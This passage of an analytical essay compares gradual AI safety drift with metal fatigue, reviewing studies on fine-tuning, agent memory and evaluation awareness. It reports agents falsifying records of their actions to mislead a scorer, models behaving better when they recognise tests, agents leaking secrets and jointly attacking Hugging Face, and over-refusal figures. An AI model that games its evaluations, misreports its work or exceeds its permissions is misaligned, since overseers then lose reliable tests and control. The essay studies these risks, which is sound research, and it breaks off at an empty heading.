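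As with loads on metal, the order made a large difference. Llama complied with 10.4 per cent of harmful requests when science questions came first, but with an average of 47.7 per cent when they came last. Random variation was much smaller. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three different random starting points, Llama's compliance rate averaged 41 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

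The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests. On a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72.4 to 12.3 per cent. The training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, and many users would welcome part of that change.

In another experiment, harm accumulated more steadily. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding examples in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. The score averages refusal of harmful requests with measures of truthfulness and social bias, so it does not show how much refusal alone declined. Each drop was slightly larger than the last, but this may only mean that legal and coding examples do more harm than medical ones. Guo and colleagues were also promoting their own remedy, which looks better the further the unprotected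 model's score falls.

Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems alone caused substantial safety losses in two models, though smaller losses than harmful data caused. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that directs a harmful request to a refusal. This would explain why refusal is easy to lose but can be recovered.

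Some apparent losses may come from how researchers count refusals. A simple program can count them by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot", but a fine-tuned model may refuse in other words. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that such programs undercount refusals in fine-tuned models and uses an AI judge instead. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used an AI judge, so this problem does not explain their result.

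Developers can reduce the damage by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusal as the forgetting of an earlier task, and tests remedies for it. It adds only one task after the safety training, so it can't show whether damage accumulates. In their three-task experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers to each round. Averaged over three of the task orders, Mistral's harmful compliance fell to 1.0 per cent, but it then refused 66.4 per cent of the harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, up from 13.0 per cent before any training.

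When trained instead to keep its original responses to those 500 examples, Mistral refused only 18.1 per cent of the harmless questions but still complied with 46.7 per cent of the harmful requests. Preventing drift therefore does not make a model safe if it was unsafe to begin with.

These experiments trained small models on data that researchers had chosen, rather than data from the models' own use. They show that continued training can weaken refusal without anyone intending it, but not that any particular product is drifting this way.

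### Safeguards in long conversations

A long conversation can weaken a model's safeguards without any change to its weights. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

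Conversation length is probably not the only cause of drift. *The Assistant Axis*, a study of several models whose weights are publicly available, identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with behaving as a helpful assistant. When a model moves away from this pattern, it is more likely to slip into harmful or bizarre behavior, which the study calls persona drift. The Decoder reports that the models stayed stable in coding conversations but moved steadily away from the pattern in therapy-like conversations with vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions of AI consciousness. A test that used only long coding sessions would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic, which supported the research, says that keeping the activity within limits can prevent this drift.

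OpenAI has since reported improvements. According to The Decoder, the company says an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI cautions that it deliberately made its tests hard, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. These figures don't show how many responses are still unsafe. A rise in safe responses from 40 to 60 per cent and a rise from 60 to 90 per cent are both improvements of 50 per cent, but the first leaves four times as many unsafe responses.

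Agents that work alone for long periods have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

Starting a new conversation removes whatever has built up in the old one, which can include useful warnings. A request that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous if the person described a plan to hurt people the day before. OpenAI has ChatGPT keep short notes on serious safety concerns for a limited time and use them in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe responses 52 per cent more often in cases of harm to others and 39 per cent more often in cases of suicide and self-harm. Stored information can therefore sometimes make a used system safer than a reset one, so the difference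 between them can be negative.

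## Experiments on AI agents that accumulate memory

Information stored during ordinary work can also make an agent less safe, without any tampering. Researchers have found this in office assistants, web agents, simulated household robots, coding agents and customer service agents. The agents' weights stayed fixed in these experiments, so any change came from what the agents had stored and later read. The results differ on how the harm develops, which matters for monitoring because a sudden decline may not give the warning that a gradual one does.

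### Office assistants that remember their email

An agent's memory is often too large for the model to read in full, so when a new task arrives, a program retrieves the stored items that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs. The simplest short-term memory returns only the latest messages. Other designs search everything the agent has stored for text similar in meaning to the new task, and some store summaries alongside the original messages or in place of them.

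The experiments tested office assistants on three collections of email. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first, which imitates a medical practice and has 13 overlapping storylines. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the second, which imitates a university registrar's office over six semesters. Each of these two has about 4,000 messages, and human reviewers checked that none contained an attack. The third collection consists of real Enron mailboxes. A violation could be a leak of private information, a promise the agent had no authority to make, or harmful advice.

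Agents with memory had higher running totals of violations on the Enron emails than the stateless control, so memory probably did some harm. But a widening gap between the totals would not prove that the harm grew as memory accumulated. If memory caused one violation in every ten sensitive emails from the first day onward, the gap would still widen, and it would widen faster as sensitive emails became more common.

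Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore rebuilt each memory at intervals of 200 messages and gave the agent the same 40 test emails each time, which the control also answered. Violations caused by memory still usually rose as the memory grew. On the two synthetic collections, designs that search widely through old messages reached rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent, while short-term memory mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. Rates on Enron were lower, at about 5 to 15 per cent, but followed the same pattern.

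The researchers chose test emails that had caused a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot run, so these percentages don't estimate how often an office assistant fails in ordinary use. If the pilot agents already had large memories, this choice would also make the rise look steeper. Violation rates also rose on a random set of emails, though they were lower, so the selection does not explain the whole effect. With 40 emails, a measured rate of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so small bumps in a curve mean little.

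Harmless records can combine into a harmful answer. In one case, an agent's memory held two emails about severance pay, one giving an employee £15,000 and the other a colleague £25,000. The memory program summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised. Other agents passed one person's details to someone else, or used an old address even though the current email corrected it.

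When the researchers shuffled the messages before building the memory, the rate still rose as more messages went in. One design, which arranges memories in a tree, did much better after a full shuffle. For most designs, the memory's contents mattered more than the order in which they arrived, whereas order makes a large difference to metal under load and to models that are fine-tuned repeatedly.

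### Errors by the automated judge

Claude Sonnet 3.5 decided which answers were violations, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers, one from an agent with memory and one from the control. The automated method flagged 161 violations as due to memory. The annotator confirmed 81 of them and found none that the method had missed. The true rates are therefore perhaps half those reported, and on the registrar's email fewer than a third of the flags were correct.

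Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every point on the curve equally and so can't create an upward trend. But in their own audit, the judge wrongly flagged 16.5 per cent of the safe answers from agents with memory and only 4.5 per cent of those from the control. Since its errors depend on whether memory is present, they may also depend on how much there is. For instance, the judge sometimes flagged a student's own record, sent to that student, as a leak. Such mistakes could become more common as the memory fills with student records. Auditing the judge separately at each memory size would show whether its error rate rises.

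The human labels still show a clear effect of memory. The annotator found 177 unsafe answers among the 855 from agents with memory (20.7 per cent) and 83 among the 855 from the control (9.7 per cent). There is therefore fairly strong evidence that memory made these assistants less safe, but weaker evidence that the harm keeps growing.

### Agents on the user's own computer

A further experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues used OpenClaw and SecLaw, programs that let an agent work on the user's own computer and store its memory as plain text files that the agent reads and writes. The researchers put unique strings in files of passwords and settings, so a text search could show whether the agent had exposed them and no judge was needed.

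The researchers used 20 routine software tasks, such as checking that a service is running. The agent had stored a note on how to do each task, and following the note carelessly could expose a password. The researchers left each note unchanged while they added up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated developer conversation to the agent's memory.

Exposures rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and program tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Claude Opus 4.6 slowest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 2 tasks out of 20 on OpenClaw but reached 6 on SecLaw. No agent warned that the job was unsafe. Each comparison is weak on its own because the counts are so small, but all seven show the same trend.

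The researchers suggest two explanations. A long memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, and routine talk about settings and services may make handling passwords seem normal. The experiment can't separate the two, but a test with the same amount of text about gardening would help, because it would lengthen the memory without mentioning anything like a password.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

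In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents that learn only from harmless tasks become more willing to carry out harmful ones. Their agents turned past tasks into short notes of advice and retrieved the three most relevant notes for each new task. Some agents used a memory prepared in advance, while others added notes as they worked. The web agents learned on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services, and the household agents learned from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home.

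The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge how many they carried out. With the prepared memory, all seven models carried out more requests in all three sets, with rises of between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, the share carried out rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues also express each rise relative to the starting rate, so Claude's six extra tasks appear as an increase of 35 per cent. Chance could explain a rise of six tasks, but it is a poor explanation for rises in all 21 comparisons, even though the comparisons share tasks and notes.

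Notes make the context longer, which can itself make a model less reliable. To test this, the researchers replaced the notes with padding of the same length that repeated and elaborated on the agent's instructions. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests carried out by five models whose memories grew as they worked.

| Test | No notes | Notes | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
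| Household hazards | 23.3 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

Padding had almost no effect, so length does not explain the rise. However, the padding contained no advice on how to do tasks, so the test does not show whether irrelevant advice would have been as harmful as relevant advice.

This result seems to conflict with the OpenClaw experiment, in which unrelated text appeared to do harm. But three short notes contain perhaps a few hundred words, while 20,000 tokens is about 15,000. A model may cope with a little extra text but lose track of its safety instructions in a lot of it.

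### Past successes as precedents

The notes themselves contain nothing dangerous. One agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved three notes advising it to activate key components, locate the objects it needed and break the task into steps. The agent explained how each note applied, then planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. None of the notes covered when to refuse a task.

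Zhao and colleagues think this bias towards action explains most of the harm. Three annotators examined cases where adding notes had made a safe response unsafe. In most of them, the notes had supplied either a general procedure, such as "open, then place", or an action that is harmless in some settings and dangerous in others, such as lighting something.

In the remaining cases, the agent had become more competent rather than less cautious, because the notes had corrected the format of its output and it could now complete a harmful task it had previously failed. The share of such cases was highest, at 39 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household test. Notes raised that model's rate of harmful actions in the test from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. If the same share applies to the overall rise, only about 4 of the 6.7 percentage points reflect a loss of caution. A lack of competence may also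 explain why the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, carried out the fewest harmful chores before it had any notes.

If agents treat past actions as precedents, records of refusals should make them refuse more, and they did. The researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. Notes that recorded refusals kept the rate of harmful actions down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Notes that recorded completed harmful tasks made the agents less safe.

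### An early rise and a plateau

Zhao and colleagues tested the agents with growing memories after every 10 web tasks or 20 household chores. Harmful actions rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting rate.

In a longer run, an agent using Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless web tasks, and its rate of harmful actions on 657 test cases rose from about 52 per cent to just over 55. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but it amounts to only about 20 more cases. The rise was little more than the 2.4 points that a fixed memory, prepared in advance, had added for the same model on the same test.

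The plateau probably occurs because these agents read three notes per task, whether the memory holds 30 or 300, so the amount of advice they get soon stops growing. When the researchers let agents read more notes at once, harmful actions became more common.

Retrieval may also explain the office assistants' curves. Short-term memory always returns a few recent messages, so the rate for agents that use it hardly changes. A search through the whole memory becomes more likely to find something unsuitable as the memory fills. If this is right, the shape of the curve depends on how the agent retrieves its memories, and an agent's age alone is a poor predictor of its risk.

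### A collapse at round 60

By contrast, the safety of a customer service agent in an earlier experiment held steady and then collapsed at round 60 of a 100-round simulation. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated conversations between users and an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The agent stored its actions and the users' ratings, and retrieved relevant records for new requests. The researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds.

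The logs suggest that a single refund caused the change. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, which served neither the company nor the purpose of the job. Deleting the record of that refund and repeating the tests would show whether it was responsible.

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues supports this explanation. They wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave seven models a new request for which the shortcut was wrong. In one case, an agent that had previously done well by reassuring patients advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. No model took a harmful shortcut without the histories, but the average rate with them was 71.8 per cent, falling to 51.4 per cent when the instructions said to treat memories only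 as references. Stored records are therefore enough to cause such shortcuts, though the figures don't measure how often they arise naturally, because the researchers designed the histories to mislead.

The agent's behaviour before round 60 may have been less steady than it appears on the curve. Even if all ten answers at a checkpoint were safe, the true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 26 per cent, since an agent with that rate would give ten safe answers about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). And because the agent was tested only every ten rounds, a change in a single round would look the same as one spread over ten.

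Memory also had a large effect on a coding agent. Shao and colleagues let an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B learn from three rounds of software repair, and asked it to write harmful code before and after. It refused 99.4 per cent of these requests before learning and 54.4 per cent afterwards. The share for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. After learning, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter. They didn't test the agent between rounds, so it is unclear whether refusals fell gradually or suddenly.

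### Other ways agents change themselves

Agents can also change by retraining their own models. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on coding problems the models wrote themselves. They tested safety every ten steps and found a gradual decline. However, the published curves are smoothed, which can make sudden drops and recoveries look gradual.

Another agent system searched for the most effective sequence of steps for writing code. After 20 rounds, its refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning sequence generated three answers and combined them into one, favouring detail, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

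Shao and colleagues also tested agents that make or adopt software tools. In 25 scenarios where an agent could make a tool and then reuse it, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. Agents that considered adopting software with hidden malicious code refused it at most 7.3 per cent of the time. These are serious weaknesses, but the tests did not compare a used system with a reset one, so they do not show whether the agents drifted or had these faults from the start.

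### Which curve resembles fatigue

The results include four shapes of curve, and the only one that accelerates comes from a simulation.

| Source | System | Tests | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Office assistants | 40 emails every 200 messages | Gradual rise in harm; nearly flat with short-term memory |
| Zhao and colleagues | Household agents | 269 hazardous tasks every 20 chores | Early rise, then plateau |
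| Shao and colleagues | Customer service agent | 10 queries every 10 rounds | Steady, then sudden collapse |
| Shao and colleagues | Models training themselves | Harmful requests every 10 training steps | Gradual decline in safety |
| Rath | Simulated teams of agents | Stability score over 50 interactions | Accelerating decline |

A fatigue crack grows slowly, speeds up and then breaks the part. An early rise followed by a plateau is almost the reverse. A gradual rise resembles the running sum in Miner's rule, but without a sudden failure at the end. The collapse at round 60 looks most like fatigue, because the agent passed its tests until shortly before it failed. But a crack grows over thousands of cycles, whereas the service agent seems, from its logs, to have failed because of one misleading reward. If so, its failure was closer to damage from a single overload.

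The published curves can't establish which process was at work, because sudden changes can produce a smooth average. Suppose that each round has a 1 in 60 chance of producing a misleading record, and that one such record is enough to change an agent for good. The chance that an agent has changed by round *n* is then

1 − (59/60)ⁿ

This is 15 per cent after 10 rounds, 64 per cent after 60 and 97 per cent after 200. Each agent changes abruptly, but the average over many agents rises quickly and then levels off. A single agent tested on many tasks can produce the same curve if it begins to fail each task when a particular note enters its memory. The plateau that Zhao and colleagues found could therefore be the combined effect of many small collapses.

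Researchers could tell these processes apart by running many copies of the same agent and recording when each one changes. If the risk is constant, an agent that has worked safely for 100 rounds is no more likely to change in the next round than a new one. In fatigue, the risk rises with use. A single collapse at round 60 fits either pattern, since with a constant risk of 1 in 60 per round, about 43 per cent of agents would last beyond round 50.

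The shape also depends on how often and for how long researchers test. The household agents' early rise happened within a few dozen chores, so tests 200 messages apart could miss a similar rise in an office assistant. A plateau over 269 chores might also be part of a slow rise over several thousand.

The accelerating curve is weak evidence that drift resembles fatigue. Rath simulated 847 workflows, and the stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath offers the simulation's parameters only on request, so readers of the paper can't check which assumptions caused the acceleration. The observation windows of up to 18 months mentioned in the paper's limitations section were also simulated, though readers could mistake them for monitoring of real systems.

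Rath's score combines features such as reply length, tool choice and agreement between agents, so it can fall without any loss of safety. In the simulation, teams with long-term memory were more stable than those without it. But real agents could become more consistent and less safe at the same time, for example by granting every refund.

### Gaps in the evidence

The experiments are short compared with the working life of an office assistant. An agent that handles 100 emails a day would finish a synthetic collection of 4,000 messages in 40 days. An 800-task run is too short to show whether a plateau lasts for years.

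None of these experiments followed an agent in real use. The Enron messages were real, but people had written them decades earlier, so the agent's replies could not affect what arrived next. In an actual office, one wrong promise might lead to more emails that repeat it, all of which the agent would store. Users might also notice the mistake and correct it.

The studies also do not replicate one another, because they used different agents, memories, tasks and measures of harm. They all found that memory from harmless work can make an agent less safe. This agreement across different methods is useful, but it doesn't confirm the curve reported in any one study. The collapse at round 60 is the result that most needs repeating, because the evidence for it comes from one model and ten queries at a time.

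Most of the models tested are now old. Only the OpenClaw and SecLaw tests used the most recent ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Results from one model are a poor guide to another, and a more capable model isn't always more resistant. Opus got worse more slowly than the other models in those tests, but in the 40 misleading histories, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the seven models despite its strong general abilities, and GPT-5 was the least.

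Standard tests have done little to fill these gaps. Chu surveyed 116 papers on the security of AI agents up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. The survey is about attacks, and one person classified all the papers. Even so, an agent could do well on every benchmark in the survey without being tested for how months of stored work affect its behaviour.

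## Where the comparison between fatigue and AI drift holds and fails

Aircraft inspections work because engineers know roughly how cracks grow. Whether inspections could protect people from a drifting AI system depends on how closely drift resembles fatigue, and hardly anyone has examined this. The economics blogger Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, compares AI safety with aviation safety. When metal fatigue causes a crash, he writes, regulators order inspections, and engineers fix each new problem as it arises. *AI Maintenance* (2023) likens an AI system to a car that needs regular servicing. Neither asks whether damage builds up in an AI system as it does in metal. The case that it does needs five premises:

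1. Small changes to the system persist.
2. Each change passes the checks applied to it.
3. The changes add up, or make one another worse.
4. Serious harm comes only when the total passes some threshold.
5. A detectable sign appears early enough for someone to act.

The first three premises are enough to show that approval at release does not guarantee acceptable behaviour later. A system could pass every check and still end up very different from the version testers approved.

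Showing that periodic inspection is enough to keep the system safe requires more. A sign has to appear early enough for an inspection to catch it, and someone has to know how fast the changes build up to choose an interval. If harm begins with the first small change, rather than at some later threshold, inspection can limit it but not prevent it. The Comet's cabin met the first three premises, yet its cracks became visible so late that an annual inspection could have missed them.

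### Erasing memory and restoring weights

A crack does not heal, but an airline can restore the aircraft by replacing the cracked part. Similarly, an operator can delete an agent's memory in seconds, and a developer can reload old weights. The difference is mainly cost, so being able to reset an AI system is not a decisive objection to the first premise.

Restoring a system requires a known good version and a reason to return to it. Suppose an operator saves an agent's memory at the end of every month and discovers after six months that the agent is leaking personal data. If the fault began in the second month, only the first copy is safe, and returning to it discards five months of useful records. If nobody knows when the fault began, the operator has to test each copy.

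OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o quickly because it still had the previous one and the fault was obvious within days. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* claims that GPT-4o apparently went on contributing to users' delusions and suicides after the rollback. Its author admits to writing it furiously in an afternoon, so the post is weak evidence about those cases. Its reasoning is still sound, since being earlier doesn't make a version safe.

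Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its past actions, such as emails it sent or refunds it paid. If ordinary work caused the drift, the same work will probably cause it again, just as a new part starts to crack under the same loads.

### An agent wiped after every task

If an operator deletes an AI office assistant's memory after every task and never changes its weights, the assistant can't drift through its memory. The results of a test at release then apply to its ten-thousandth task as well as its first, provided the tasks stay similar. If each task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in 10,000 tasks is still 63 per cent. But the risk per task does not rise with use, so there would be no point in retiring the assistant at a certain age.

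Small changes can persist even in an agent that officially has no memory, because it may read files it wrote earlier. Suppose an office assistant mistakenly enters a discount for one customer in a shared spreadsheet on Monday. On Tuesday, with its memory erased, it reads the spreadsheet and offers the discount to everyone. A full wipe would have to cover everything the agent can write and later read, which for a useful assistant might include most of the office's records.

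### Whether small changes escape notice and add up

Testers can catch a series of small changes by comparing each new version with the original. This answers the second premise well, but only for behaviour that the check measures, and OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Checking each stored memory separately would not help much either, since the two emails that led an assistant to invent a severance offer were both accurate.

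The third premise could fail because changes cancel out. Suppose an agent goes through 100 changes, and each moves its rate of unsafe actions by 0.1 percentage points. If all the changes go in the same direction, the net change is 10 points. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the rate, the net change is typically about 1 point, because the sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number.

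In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers claim that the most advanced AI systems will fail unpredictably rather than through coherent misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne thinks this claim needs closer scrutiny. Even if it is true, an agent whose individual mistakes are unpredictable could still make more of them every month.

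In the known cases of drift, the changes kept going in the same direction. Cursor's scoring kept rewarding its coding model for avoiding risky edits, and notes from completed tasks kept encouraging agents to act. Even random changes would leave some agents much less safe than others. Among 1,000 agents whose safety typically changed by a total of 1 point, the worst would probably end up more than 3 points less safe than it started.

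The first three premises therefore hold for at least some systems that keep memories or continue training, so approval at release is an unreliable guide to how those systems will behave later.

### Where harm begins

A cracked wing carries its load until it breaks, but an agent that leaks personal data in 2 per cent of its emails harms people from the first leak. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI typically fails by degrading rather than stopping, so a firm should define in advance when a worsening model counts as failed. The firm chooses that threshold, and the model can harm people before reaching it.

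A real threshold can still arise because the people around the agent can correct only so many mistakes. If staff can correct 20 a day, an agent that makes 10 or 15 does little damage, but one that makes 30 leaves ten uncorrected each day.

Metal doesn't fail at an exact threshold either. Miner's rule predicts failure when the damage sum reaches one, but the model in *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) treats the sum at failure as varying around one, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About one component in 75 would then fail before its damage sum reached 0.5. Engineers can allow for this variation because they have an accepted figure for it, but no such figure exists for AI agents.

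### No agreed measure and no growth law

Engineers can measure a crack's length and use it to calculate how long the part will last, but drift has no agreed measure. Researchers have counted leaks, refusals, harmful browser tasks and edits to code, and an agent could improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Without an agreed measure, nobody can say how much drift is critical or how often a test would detect a given amount.

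Rates of change are hard to establish even for machines. *Rethinking System Health Management* (2019) notes that degradation is highly uncertain even under identical test conditions, and that a redesign or a change in use makes existing degradation models obsolete. Obsolescence is a bigger problem for AI because developers replace their models so often. If it takes six months to measure how fast an agent drifts and the developer replaces the model every four months, the result always describes a model that is no longer in use. A law of drift that held for many AI models, as the Paris law holds for many alloys with different constants, would solve this, but nobody appears to have found one.

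A sign of damage is little help to people who cannot interpret it. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, which accompanies a book on AI risk, gives an example close to fatigue. The submersible *Titan* took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and repeated dives weakened its carbon-fibre hull. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them when critics questioned the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives, then imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

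The warning came 11 months before the accident, but OceanGate had no theory of the hull with which to judge which readings were dangerous. An operator who saw an office agent's violation rate rise from 2 to 3 per cent would similarly be unable to tell whether it would stop at 4 per cent or go on to 40.

### Fleets of identical copies

Aircraft of the same type fail at different times, so the first failure can alert airlines to inspect the rest. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type accumulate flights at the same rate, with a typical life of 60,000 flights and about two-thirds lasting between 44,000 and 81,000. If the logarithm of life is normally distributed, the first would fail at about 23,000 flights and the tenth at about 30,000. Airlines would have several thousand flights after the first failure to inspect the others.

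Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so if one has a weakness, they all do. A message that makes one copy leak a password may make every copy that receives it do the same. Separate memories make the copies somewhat different, because a copy used in payroll for a year has read different records from one used in sales. Safeguards can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether techniques for keeping AI safe fail independently or under the same conditions. The answer determines how much protection developers gain by combining them.

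A hypothetical fleet has 1,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day. One task in 100,000 leaves a record in memory that makes any agent using that memory unsafe. If every agent has its own memory, about one agent becomes unsafe each day, and about 95 are unsafe after 100 days. If they all share one memory, the whole fleet has a 63 per cent chance of becoming unsafe on the first day and a more than 99 per cent chance of doing so within five days.

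The shared memory makes the problem easier to fix, since deleting one record corrects every agent. But the operator has less time to find that record, and no unaffected deployed agents to compare with the faulty ones. The fleet also gains as much experience in a day as a lone agent does in 1,000 days, so its calendar age understates its experience, just as the age of Aloha's aircraft understated the fatigue from their frequent short flights.

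Something similar happened in July 2026 during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* summarises an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately set up a shared message board. Two days later they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more than 90 per cent of the agents then on the board took part. The case shows that shared text can lead supposedly separate copies to fail together, although it was not drift from ordinary work, because the agents were attempting hacking tasks, some of them impossible.

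### Systems that recognise a test

A crack grows at the same rate whether or not anyone inspects it, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. This is the most serious difference between fatigue and drift, because a system could behave well in every test and badly between tests.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the study's researchers inserted or removed thoughts about evaluation in the models' written reasoning, and that this changed how often the models took covert actions. Because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves, the result is evidence that thinking about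 a test causes changes in behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who co-wrote the study, say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Anthropic found a similar effect by changing a model's internal activity. When it suppressed a pattern of activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, according to the company's report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes much the same result for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

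Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

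A larger experiment, which Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. Their compliance differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the prompt suggested that someone might monitor the answers.

### When tests make a model look worse

OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether a coding agent respects warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0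 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

Telling the models about the evaluation made no significant difference, but success rose substantially when the researchers named the correct objective and fell when they named a wrong one. Success also varied with the models' own guesses. It was 61.3 per cent when they guessed the objective correctly, compared with 22.8 per cent when they took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, but the experiment with stated objectives doesn't depend on that match.

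A model can therefore behave differently in a test because it has misunderstood what the testers want, without trying to deceive them. But deception does occur. In the July 2026 incident, METR found 96 agents that had falsified records of their own actions. The agents were trying to mislead the program that scored them, and Astral Codex Ten notes that they did little to hide from people.

If an inspector misses one crack in ten, engineers can measure that miss rate and allow for it. But evaluation awareness can bias a test in either direction, and the bias can change with the model and the task, so evaluators cannot correct for it from the test result alone.

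### Whether testers can tell that a model has noticed

Testers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests without prompting only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, so anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

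Internal activity might reveal what a model's reasoning leaves out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights. In all six, a simple measurement of internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary requests better than chance, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness. However, the measurement poorly predicted which answers would show such signs.

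To check such methods properly, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. So Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognised one, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted the symbol. The model printed it in 99.7 per cent of answers to a general-knowledge exam but only 5 per cent of answers to a set of harmful requests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recognising exam questions than about recognising safety tests.

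### How awareness could hide drift

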